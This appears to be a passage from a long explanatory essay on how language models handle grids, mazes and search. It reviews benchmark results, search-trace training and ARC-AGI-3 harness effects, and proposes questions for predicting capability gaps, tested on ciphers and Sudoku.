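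GPT-5-mini did no better with lists, although it could evidently read them. In a separate test on the 5×5 mazes, it used such lists to judge which of two squares was closer to a third, and got every question right. Its low result may be partly due to the scoring, which counted a route only if it matched the reference exactly, even though the mazes had loops and could have more than one good route.

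The formats may also have differed in more than layout. The mazes in the lists have walls between squares, which a drawing with one symbol per square can't show. Drawing a 5×5 maze with its walls would need the 11×11 board described above, so some of the difficulty could come from the board's size.

### Asking for the same distance twice

If a model builds a lasting picture of a maze, it should be able to reuse a distance it has just worked out. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* tests this by asking four questions about one maze in a single prompt, with the fourth repeating the first. The questions include whether one square is closer to a second square than to a third.

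Gemini and GPT-5-mini usually solved the repeated question from scratch, while Claude often referred to its previous analysis and gave a much shorter answer. This didn't make Claude more accurate. Its score was the same both times, at about half right, which is no better than guessing. DeepSeek also gave a short answer the second time, but it was right on 84% of the smallest mazes, up from 50%, so it must have changed its answer on at least a third of them.

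The paper concludes that models treat each spatial question independently instead of building up knowledge. Claude's answers don't fit that description, and Gemini's are weak evidence for it, since repeating a calculation is a sensible precaution. DeepSeek's changed answers are the best evidence of an unstable picture of the maze.

In a second test, the models answered three questions about the corners and the centre, and were told that they could reuse earlier work. Gemini and Claude scored about two percentage points higher on the third question than on the first two, while GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek scored about two points lower. But the models had little to reuse, because the third question depends on the distances from the top-right corner to the bottom-left corner and to the centre, which neither of the first two questions involves.

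### Larger grids

Bai and colleagues tested how accuracy changes with size on grids of up to 300 by 300 squares. They ran each setting ten times. The table compares average accuracy, in per cent, on the five smallest and the five largest grids in each task:

| Task (largest width) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the quarter that contains an X (300) | 80 → 22 | 86 → 35 | 98 → 61 | 98 → 58 |
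| Reflect an X and give its new position (200) | 6 → 0 | 14 → 0 | 62 → 0 | 70 → 0 |
| Find the letters nearest to and farthest from an X (200) | 44 → 0 | 76 → 8 | 96 → 40 | 100 → 16 |
| Slide an X until it hits a wall or the edge (75) | 28 → 8 | 64 → 16 | 92 → 2 | 88 → 20 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time in the first task, so GPT-4o had lost all useful information about the largest grids. The models usually named the correct quarter for where they placed the X, but they often put it in the wrong position. In the task with the nearest and farthest letters, though, about half of each model's errors were mistakes in arithmetic rather than in reading the grid.

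The word searches give more direct evidence that columns are harder to read than rows. Models did best with words written left to right, worse with words written backwards along a row, and worst with words that ran up a column. Backward and upward words are both rare in training text, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain why the upward ones were harder. Letters in a backward word are still next to each other in the text, while those in an upward word are a full row apart.

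A similar problem in games prompted the study. When Bai and colleagues had models play Connect 4 on a text board, the models understood the strategy but still made invalid moves. They misread the board or ignored gravity, the rule that a disc falls to the lowest free space in its column. To apply that rule, a model has to read down a column. Bai and colleagues mention these errors only as motivation and didn't count them.

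Newer models read small grids almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues asked models for the row and column of a marked square on text boards of 6 to 12 squares a side. GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were right at least 98% of the time at every size. The much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking fell from 96.7% on the smallest boards to 61.7% on the largest. These boards are much smaller than the largest grids tested in 2025, so the results don't show how well the newest models would do on grids that large.

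### Pictures instead of text

An image keeps the rows and columns in place, and Bai and colleagues thought in 2025 that models would probably do better with one. Most tests since then have found the opposite, at least for weaker models. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B solved about 10% of a set of spatial puzzles from text and 2.8% when it also received pictures of them. The paper also cites two studies from 2025. Models did no better with pictures than with text in one, and notably worse in the other.

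*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) tested how well three models could copy 15×15 grids from images. The grids were drawn either with dots and # signs or with plain black and white squares. Claude Opus 4.6 copied 91% of the cells correctly from the characters and 67% from the plain squares. ChatGPT 5.2 scored 91% and 66%, and Gemini 3 scored 84% and 73%. On average, about 60 of the 225 cells were black, so a blank copy would have scored 73%, and no model clearly beat that with plain squares. Since both versions were images, the models seem to be much better at locating printed characters than shapes.

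The strongest models can do well with mazes shown as images. In *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 mazes from images. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, when GPT-6.1 had to give the whole route at once, it solved 89.3% of mazes from images and 82.2% from text. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved about 98% either way. A good score on images doesn't show that a model avoids text, because Rodríguez Salgado found that models typically converted the picture into a text grid and then worked through that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so even when told not to.

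Counting rows and columns is also a large part of the difficulty when the grid is an image. When Zhang and colleagues printed row and column numbers along the edges of maze images, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy at locating a marked square rose from 23.3% to 75.4%, and the share of mazes it solved rose from 13.8% to 38.7%. Even GPT-6.1 located only 43.3% of marked squares on mazes with flat colours and no grid lines, but 88.8% once the mazes had numbers.

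There is little evidence so far that training on images teaches a model about space in a way that helps it with text. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) compared four image-trained models with text-only relatives and found no clear link between image training and reasoning about text grids. All four did better than their relatives at composing structures from coordinates, but on navigation one did better, another worse and a third about the same. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* found no benefit on text puzzles.

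Training a model to read boards helps it a lot with tasks presented as images. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 20,000 questions about what pictured boards contained and where, changing only the part of the model that processes images. It then solved 67.1% of mazes from images, up from 13.8%, although the training had included no mazes. Text doesn't pass through that part of the model, so the training couldn't improve its use of text grids.

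### Misreading and bad planning

When a model gives a wrong route through a pictured maze, it may have mistaken a wall for an open square, or it may have read the maze correctly and planned badly. Giving the model a correct text version of the picture can show which happened. With the same low reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 2 of Rodríguez Salgado's mazes from images and 80 from text, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 from images and 90 from text. Both models could plan most of the routes once they had the right grid.

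Failure on a text grid is harder to interpret because the model still has to read the grid. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested smaller steps on boards from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They asked whether a single move would make the player walk, push a box or be blocked in one of three ways. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct was right 22% of the time with a text board, close to the 20% expected from guessing. When they replaced the board with a statement of what the next two squares in the direction of movement contained, it was right 96.3% of the time, so it could apply the rules but couldn't find the relevant squares on the board.

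After the same kind of training on pictured boards, this model located every marked square in an image, but its accuracy at predicting single moves from images stayed at 20.7%. Naming a square's position evidently didn't help it find the squares next to the player. The Thinking version already predicted moves well from text, and its accuracy with images rose from 50.0% to 89.3% after training, so most of its earlier errors had come from misreading the images.

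Researchers can isolate planning by comparing how well a model chooses a route with how well it follows one. Ithivatana and Bennett (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Reasoning Using LLMs*, gave GPT-5-mini both tasks in a warehouse laid out as a grid. The model followed short and moderately long instructions accurately, but did much worse when it had to find the shortest route itself.

The strongest models that Zhang and colleagues tested also had more trouble with planning than with reading the board. GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash located squares on text boards and predicted single moves almost perfectly. In one version of Sokoban, they saw the board again at least once every three moves but still failed 13–19% of the puzzles. Of their 140 failures, 131 ended with a push that made the puzzle impossible to solve.

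## Finding a path across a grid

A model that has read a maze correctly still has to find a way through it. The textbook method is breadth-first search, which explores outwards from the start until it reaches the goal. Working through this search by hand on a small maze shows roughly how much a model has to compute and remember.

### Breadth-first search by hand

This is the maze from the previous section, with the start at (0,0) and the goal at (4,4):

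```
S.#..
#.#.#
....#
.##..
...#G
```

In each round, the search looks in all four directions from every square it reached in the previous round. It adds any open square it hasn't reached yet and notes which square led to it.

| Round | New squares |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0,1) from (0,0) |
| 2 | (1,1) from (0,1) |
| 3 | (2,1) from (1,1) |
| 4 | (2,0) and (2,2) from (2,1) |
| 5 | (3,0) from (2,0); (2,3) from (2,2) |
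| 6 | (4,0) from (3,0); (1,3) and (3,3) from (2,3) |
| 7 | (4,1) from (4,0); (0,3) from (1,3); (3,4) from (3,3) |
| 8 | (4,2) from (4,1); (0,4) from (0,3); (4,4) from (3,4) |

Round 8 reaches the goal. The search then follows its notes backwards, from (4,4) to (3,4), (3,3) and so on to the start, and reverses the list to get the eight-step route. No shorter route exists, because the search covers every square seven steps away before trying any eight steps away.

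The route uses nine squares, but the search had to record all 17 open squares and look in four directions from 14 of them, a total of 56 checks. It also had to track which square led to each one and which squares it still had to explore. A 20×20 maze can require up to 1,600 checks.

A model that answers without writing any of this down has to choose its first turn in a single forward pass.

### Dead ends

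Now suppose a walker doesn't search and always steps to the neighbouring square closest to the goal, counting rows plus columns and ignoring walls. This rule works in this maze. At the fork at (2,1), the square to the right is four steps from the goal and the one to the left is six, so the walker correctly turns right.

If the goal moves to (4,2) and the walls stay the same, the shortest route still has eight steps, but it turns left at (2,1) and goes round the bottom-left corner. The walker turns right again because (2,2) is only two squares above the goal, but the square between them is a wall. Both ways out of (2,2) lead away from the goal, and the rule makes the walker turn right every time it returns to (2,1), so it never reaches the goal.

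To escape, the walker has to remember where it has been. Depth-first search does this by following one branch to its end and then backing up to the last fork with an untried branch. A language model that writes a route without searching is similar to the forgetful walker, because a step towards the goal is usually a plausible continuation.

### What finished paths teach

A finished route leaves out the dead ends that someone explored or ruled out to find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a very simple task to test what a model learns from such routes. Several separate arms lead out from a central point, and the model has to write the arm that ends at the goal. For example, take the arms 5–8–2, 5–1–9 and 5–3–7. The model receives the connections in random order:

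```
1-9  5-3  8-2  5-8  3-7  5-1    start 5, goal 2
```

The answer is 5, 8, 2, which is easy to find by working backwards from 2. But in ordinary training, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. To predict the 2, it already has the 8 and only needs to find the connection that begins with 8. The same shortcut works for every point on a longer arm except the first one after the centre. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

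Once a model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to plan only from the first point on the arm. That point gives very little guidance, because a method for tracing the arm back from the goal produces a random answer whether one of its steps is wrong or all of them are. With ten possible operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible methods.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two GPT-style transformers and a Mamba model on 200,000 of these graphs. The models learned the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking an arm at random, which gives 20% with five arms. When the researchers supplied a random first point, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Models that learned to write the route backwards did far better, because only one path leads back from the goal. The networks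 were therefore capable of solving the task, and the failure came from how they were learning it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that this flaw would also affect harder kinds of planning, such as plotting a story. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that small changes make the task learnable with ordinary next-token training. One change was to randomly hide or replace some of the earlier tokens, so the model couldn't always rely on the shortcut. He argues that the task is hard because it is so minimal that it has no easier parts for a model to learn first. But his methods all struggled as the graphs grew, and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) still describes the original task as a textbook failure of next-token learning.

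The choice of training examples also matters. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to name the next point on the way to a goal in a network of one-way connections. In most randomly generated networks, looking one or two steps ahead is enough, and a model trained on such networks failed when it had to look further. Another model, trained on an even mix of short and long searches, answered almost perfectly on networks of up to 41 points, even when it had to look 20 steps ahead.

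Saparov and colleagues then worked out how the successful models did this. For each point, the hidden state held the set of points reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets, so the distance covered could double from layer to layer. Theorists had described this doubling method for mazes, and the models learned it without any demonstration.

But as the networks to search got larger, fewer training runs succeeded, and adding parameters to the models didn't help. Training the models to write out a depth-first search made the task easier to learn, though they still struggled with larger networks. Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers would not learn to search through standard training. That looks too pessimistic now that reasoning models solve mazes of moderate size, although developers train those models partly by rewarding correct answers. The experiments also used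 tiny models, and the researchers acknowledged that much larger ones might behave differently.

Recent theory is more encouraging. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer with two layers can learn depth-first search from suitable written examples and then apply it to new graphs. They also proved that a transformer with *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, can look

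1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

steps ahead when it chooses a branch. That is two steps with three layers and nine with six, enough for the whole of the five-by-five maze. The first proof depends on carefully chosen training data, so it doesn't imply that a model will learn to search from ordinary text.

### Training on the search itself

If finished paths leave out the search, developers can add it to the training data. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on records of searches by a method called A\*. For each square, A\* adds the number of steps taken to reach it to the distance left to the goal if there were no walls, and it explores the square with the lowest total next.

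In the maze with its goal at (4,2), A* makes the same first choice as the forgetful walker, because (2,2) has a total of 4 + 2 = 6 and (2,0) has 4 + 4 = 8. But A* keeps (2,0) on its list. The squares on the right soon reach totals of 10, so A* goes back to (2,0) before exploring them. Lehnert and colleagues wrote down each of these steps as a few tokens giving the square's coordinates and the two numbers in its total.

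One group of models learned to write a record of the whole search and then the route, while another learned to write only the route. On mazes, the smallest search-writing model, with 15 million parameters, beat a route-only model with 175 million. The gap was widest when training data was scarce and when mazes were large. In more than 90% of test mazes, the search-writing models reproduced search records thousands of tokens long without error.

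The researchers also tested the models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They had one model write many searches for each training puzzle, kept the shortest one that led to an optimal solution, and trained the model further on those. After three rounds, the resulting model, which they named Searchformer, wrote searches that were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*.

| Model | Parameters | Sokoban puzzles solved | Solved in the fewest moves |
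|---|---|---|---|
| Route only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Search, then route | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Searchformer | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Route only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

The large route-only model did about as well as Searchformer, so models can learn a good deal of planning from finished solutions, but they need more parameters or more examples.

Lehnert and colleagues credit the improvement to the extra computation a model can do while it writes the search. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the content of the search matters. They trained half-billion-parameter models on 30×30 mazes, giving some models correct A* records and others records taken from different mazes. The models with the wrong records did about as well, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Models trained on correct records often wrote an invalid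 search and then a correct route. Rewarding correct routes improved the routes but not the searches.

A search of a different maze can't contain the answer, so these models must have found their routes some other way. The extra tokens may have given them more room to compute, or the records may have affected training in some unidentified way. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than its meaning. The experiments show that a correct route after a written search doesn't prove that the model used the search to find it. However, they used small models trained on a single task, so they don't show that a chatbot's chain of thought is equally irrelevant to its answers.

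### Walking without a map

In all these tests, the model receives the whole maze at once. *MazeEval* (Einarsson, July 2025) instead gave the model only its own coordinates, those of the goal, the distance to the nearest wall in each direction, and the same information for every position it had already visited. At each step, the model used this information to choose a direction. The mazes ranged from 5×5 to 15×15, with five of each size, and each had a single route through it.

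OpenAI's o3 solved all of them, and its routes were on average close to the shortest. In additional single trials, it solved a 30×30 maze but failed on a 40×40 one. The other seven models did much worse. Claude Sonnet 4 solved at least one maze at 12×12, and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved at least one at 11×11. Three others solved nothing larger than 8×8, and GPT-4o-mini solved none.

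Every failure was a loop, which ended the run when the model visited the same square for the tenth time. The test made loops the most likely way to fail, because a model that wandered around one part of the maze would usually reach that limit before it used up its moves (243 in a 9×9 maze). The models rarely walked into walls, so they could use the distances they received. They also had a complete record of where they had been but still went back, as the forgetful walker does, although Einarsson didn't test whether they were following a similar rule.

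Einarsson ran the same mazes with instructions in Icelandic, and the largest maze that the three Claude and Gemini models could solve shrank to 8×8. The coordinates were the same in both languages, so the models' navigation must depend partly on the language of the prompt. Einarsson takes this as evidence that their navigation comes from linguistic patterns. A simpler possibility is that models generally reason worse in languages with less training text.

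*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tested nine models on three text maps of 19 by 21 squares, where most squares began as question marks. Each move revealed a five-by-five window around the model, and revealed squares stayed visible. GPT-5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B reached the goal every time. On the layout with the most tempting recesses, GPT-5 averaged 48 steps, while the shortest route was 25.

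Several other models did worse than random moves, which reached the goal in 3–8% of attempts. These models tended to go up and to the right, so they got stuck in corners closed on those two sides, sometimes repeating the same moves more than a hundred times. They received only the current map and the one before it, so they had no record of the repetition.

Sandfuchs and colleagues conclude that even the successful models follow rules of thumb instead of searching, because their routes are long. But reliably taking the shortest route requires knowing the whole map. An explorer who starts without a map will sometimes enter a dead end, and the study didn't compare the models with a conventional exploration program, so the detours alone can't show how GPT-5 chose its steps.

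A model must also decide what to assume about unknown squares. In *Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026), every route to the goal on one map crossed squares marked as unknown. A model could treat these squares as open and draw a route, or treat them as blocked and report that there was none. GPT-5 gave a valid answer in 93 of 100 runs, and its errors included diagonal moves, which the rules forbade. It made no errors on three fully visible maps, while GPT-4o's success rate was 80% on the easiest and zero on the other two. Each figure comes from a single map, so it is weak evidence of how the models would do on other maps of similar difficulty.

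### Is a written search spatial planning?

In March 2026, Rodríguez Salgado ran a benchmark that gave models pictures of mazes, so the results depend on both reading a maze and planning a route. The main set had 100 mazes of up to 13 by 13 squares, and a model had to give a shortest route or recognise that there was none. GPT-5.4 solved 91% with medium reasoning effort. With reasoning switched off, it solved 12%, and five other models solved between 2% and 15%. The 15% score was from GPT-5.5, which Rodríguez Salgado added in April. Without it, the range was 2–12%.

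For GPT-5.4, the low score without reasoning was mostly a planning failure. It solved all eight mazes with few or no walls, but only one of the 15 in which a quarter of the squares were walls. It also reported a route in 25 of the 28 mazes that had none. To rule out a route, a model has to explore every reachable square, which is hard to do in one pass. With medium reasoning effort, it reported a nonexistent route in six of them.

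GPT-5.4 solved three of ten further mazes, which measured 20 by 20, and GPT-5.5 solved four. Rodríguez Salgado attributes this drop to the limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, which he thinks leaves too little room for a long search. But GPT-5.5 ran out of tokens on only two of the six mazes it failed. It wrongly answered that another had no solution, and for the other three it gave the right length but a route that didn't match any the scoring program had stored. The program stored at most 50 shortest routes for each maze, so it might have rejected a correct route if a maze had more.

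Rodríguez Salgado argues that high scores on this benchmark aren't evidence of spatial planning. Models turn the picture into text and try paths one after another, and they score higher when allowed more tokens. He writes that a person can trace a 20×20 maze by eye in seconds. When he told GPT-5.4 to trace the route visually and not to write out a grid or a search, it solved 17 of 20 mazes, compared with 19 under the normal instructions.

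Rodríguez Salgado is probably right if "spatial planning" means solving a maze the way people do. But computer scientists count breadth-first search as planning, and a robot that finds its way with A* is planning a path through space. By that standard, a model that compares routes and picks the shortest is planning too, however slowly. He also didn't time any people, who may take longer than he assumes to solve a 20×20 maze with many dead ends.

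The evidence about the models' method is also incomplete. The detailed written searches that he quotes come from Claude models, most of which scored badly, while OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning. At low effort, GPT-5.5 used about 1,000 tokens per maze. A nine-by-nine maze with a quarter of its squares blocked has about 60 open squares, so a full breadth-first search would need about 240 checks. At five tokens per check, that would take 1,200 tokens, not counting the grid itself. This rough estimate suggests that GPT-5.5 does some of the search inside its forward passes or skips branches that look unpromising. Valmeekam and colleagues' results are another reason not to assume that a model's written steps fully describe how it found the route.

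### ARC-AGI-3

Mazes have clear rules and a marked goal. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based games that are played on a grid but come without instructions. A player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan the moves. Some games involve finding a path, but a model that can solve any maze could still fail if it never works out the goal.

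When the benchmark came out, every leading model scored below 1%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.50%. People had solved every game. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one version of the test and 99.9% in another.

The two versions used different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model in a test, which controls what the model is shown, what it may remember and which tools it has. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. These are the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

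| Effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra did almost as well at the lowest effort setting as at the highest. In the standard harness, even maximum effort didn't make up for what it lost between requests. Astra could evidently work out the games, and its main difficulty was remembering its conclusions. The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from preserving the reasoning and how much from condensing the conversation.

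The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions they need. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With its reasoning preserved and effort at maximum, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. It therefore wasn't solving the games by trying random moves until something worked, although it may have considered many moves in its reasoning before making one.

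In its notes, Astra developed a shorthand for positions, controls and plans. ARC Prize gives several examples:

| Note | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | On turn 5, the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west |
| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18)` | Where to click for two of the controls |
| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | Three changes to make, in order, to the mechanisms with colours 8 and 10 |

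Such notes record the current state and the unfinished plan, much as breadth-first search tracks the squares it has reached and those it still has to explore. They also use coordinates, which models usually read more reliably than a drawn grid. Other models have written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and compact.

In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote `maze_solver.py` to find routes, then added a program for combat and another to predict the patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Once it has a correct map, ordinary software can search it without the errors that models make when they search in writing, but Astra still had to read the board and discover the rules first. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance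 of the model and its tools, since the people it tested had no code interpreter and nothing to take notes on.

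## What these cases teach about predicting capability gaps

GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that it can be hard to tell what even an existing model can do. Predicting what future models will be bad at is harder still. Rhyme, chess and mazes were all capability gaps, meaning tasks at which a model is much worse than its general ability would suggest. Forecasters can use the causes of these gaps to form four questions to ask about any other task.

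### Four questions about a task

One way to predict a capability gap is to check whether the input contains the information a task needs in a usable form. Rhyme depends on sound, which tokens don't encode. In a maze drawn as text, a square and the one below it are a full row of characters apart.

A language model is more likely to struggle with a task when many steps depend on earlier ones and it can't write them down. For example, tracking five cups through eighty swaps is hard in one forward pass but easy if the model can list the cups' positions after each swap.

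Whether training contained a task and rewarded doing it well helps predict whether a model will struggle with it. Training on records of games between strong players rewards a model for predicting good moves, but training on finished routes through mazes gives it little practice at searching.

A model may fail a test despite having the ability it measures, because the prompt uses an unfamiliar format or because the software cuts off long answers or discards the model's notes.

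The answers are guesses about causes until someone changes the suspected cause and tests the model again:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The input hides information | Give the same information in another form, without giving away the answer | The model does no better |
| The task has too many dependent steps | Allow or forbid written steps, on short and long problems | Writing helps equally at every length |
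| Training offered little practice | Train the model on the task, or compare a common version with an equally complex rare one | Training doesn't help, or both versions go equally well |
| The test hides an ability | Keep the model and change the prompt, the limits or the memory | Scores hardly change |

These experiments often change two things at once. Putting slashes between a word's letters shows the model how it is spelled, but also gives the model more tokens to compute with. The experiments can still rule out an explanation. Scores hardly changed when Epoch AI let models that had run out of tokens submit a chess move anyway, so cut-off answers can't have been the main reason models did badly on its puzzles.

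### Predicting errors from probability

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones, and worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, because the models learn to predict internet text. They expected unlikely inputs to hurt performance too, but less. They expected these effects even on tasks with exactly one right answer, such as decoding a cipher.

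The rot-13 cipher moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. People use it online to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times as common in internet text as the same cipher with a shift of two. Someone who can decode one can decode the other, but GPT-4 did much better with rot-13.

The effect of an unlikely answer follows from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an answer, given the input, is proportional to

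P(input | answer) × P(answer).

Suppose a model has learned the cipher only roughly. It assigns the coded message a probability of 0.9 given the correct sentence and 0.05 given a certain wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text, multiplying each probability by how common its sentence is gives a ratio of 0.9 to 5, so the model outputs the wrong sentence. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, the 0.05 would be zero, and it wouldn't matter how common the wrong sentence was. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models do this calculation, only that their errors should look as if they did. In one case, GPT-4 decoded the invented name "Annathon" as "Annabeth".

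These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% (likely answer) | 13% (unlikely answer) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (likely answer) | 53% (unlikely answer) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (common variant) | 23% (rare variant) |
| Encode a sentence in rot-13 | 21% (likely input) | 11% (unlikely input) |

Something other than tokenization must have caused most of the errors on these tasks, even though many of the tasks involve single letters. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are single tokens, it got 99.9% right, which shows that it had access to the spelling. They also deliberately chose tasks on which they expected GPT-4 to make mistakes, so the results show which conditions make errors more likely, but not how common such errors are in ordinary use.

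OpenAI's o1, a new kind of model, allowed a better test. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the experiments with an early version of o1 and found that the gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. The model scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters, though it used far more tokens for the second letters. A gap reappeared when the task got harder. If every word in a list began with "i", o1 was much better at putting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse order. It was also still less accurate when the correct answer was an unlikely sentence. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

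The predictions held for a model that didn't exist when McCoy and colleagues made them, but they gave only the direction of each effect. Someone using them in 2023 could have predicted which of two tasks a reasoning model would do worse on, but not that the difference would sometimes be a tenth of a percentage point.

### What a failed test can show

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and one of GPT-3's first outside users, offered a rule for interpreting such tests: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having the model generate an answer. If a model decodes a long cipher correctly, it must have learned how, because it could hardly do so by luck, but a model that fails might succeed with another prompt.

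Gwern attributed most of GPT-3's failures to four causes: too little room for the text, a poor prompt, byte-pair encoding, and randomness in how the software picks tokens. It was worth considering that language models might be unable to do the task only after ruling these out. This caution was reasonable. A better prompt raised GPT-3's score from below chance to over 70% on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis collected questions that defeated a modified GPT-3 in the text game AI Dungeon, and the original GPT-3 then answered half of them.

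Trying many prompts can also create a false impression of ability. Suppose a model can't do a task at all, but each prompt has a 5% chance of producing a convincing score. Someone who tries twenty prompts has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one such score. The best prompt therefore needs a second test on new questions.

Failures can also be good evidence that a model lacks a capability if researchers look beyond its final answer. Gwern gave GPT-3 the parity problem, which asks whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The model gave both answers a probability of almost exactly 50%, no matter how many examples the prompt contained. A model with partial knowledge would have given the right answer a higher probability. Another prompt might still have worked, but these probabilities are much stronger evidence than a few wrong answers.

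The rule has a practical limit, because users may not see an ability that needs special prompting. Dynomight's prompts got GPT-4o to play good chess, but someone who just typed a move into a chat window faced a weak opponent. Forecasters should state whether they are predicting performance with ordinary or special prompts. A company that wants a chatbot to play chess with customers needs to know how the model responds to ordinary requests, while someone worried about misuse needs to know the best result a determined user could get.

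A model's success with a special prompt can also be an early sign that a gap is about to close. GPT-3 failed at some simple arithmetic problems but solved them when users presented them as a dialogue with a cartoon character, which led it to work step by step. Reasoning models later did this without being asked.

### Trying the questions on Sudoku

Sudoku is a useful check because none of the four questions came from it. The player fills a nine-by-nine grid so that each row, column and three-by-three box contains the digits 1 to 9 once. Language models' results on Sudoku were already public, so this check can show whether the questions fit a new case, but not whether they would have predicted the results.

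A Sudoku written as text contains all the digits needed to solve it. The digits of each column and box are scattered through the text, but in a grid of only 81 squares this should cause serious reading problems only for weaker models. The number of steps that depend on one another looks like a bigger obstacle. A puzzle can leave more than fifty squares empty, and each digit limits the others, so models should fail if they answer without first working through the steps.

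Writing out the steps should help a model solve Sudoku, but the chance of a mistake grows with each digit it fills in. A model that gets each digit right 95% of the time would complete a four-by-four puzzle with ten empty squares about 60% of the time, but a full-sized puzzle with 55 empty squares only about 6% of the time. Models should do better at ordinary Sudoku than at rarer puzzles because it is common in training text. If the test allows code, the difficulty should mostly disappear, because conventional programs solve Sudoku easily.

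The results for models without long reasoning fit these expectations. *LR^2Bench* (2025) tested five Llama and Mistral models, and none solved a single full-sized puzzle, although the best model solved 26% of the easy four-by-four ones. Llama 3.3 70B gave a complete answer to every full-sized puzzle, but every answer was wrong.

Seely, Imajuku and colleagues (2025), in *Sudoku-Bench*, tested models on 100 puzzles, most of which add unusual rules to the ordinary ones. The table gives the percentage that each model solved in a single response:

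| Model, May 2025 | 4×4 | 6×6 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 73.3 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |

Puzzle size had the expected effect, but written reasoning helped less on the large puzzles than the question about steps would suggest. Sakana AI (2025), the Japanese company behind the benchmark, first blamed a failure to stay consistent over long chains of reasoning. If that were the main problem, giving the model an updated board after each correct digit should have helped. Seely and colleagues tried this and found little improvement on the larger puzzles, although each attempt ended at the first wrong digit, so the model had no chance to recover.

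They concluded that models mainly failed to find the "break-in", the first deduction that lets a solver make progress on a puzzle. In one puzzle, an expert found it in about four and a half minutes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro understood the rules but soon started guessing. None of the four questions covers finding a good idea, so a forecaster who relied on them would have been too optimistic about reasoning models in 2025.

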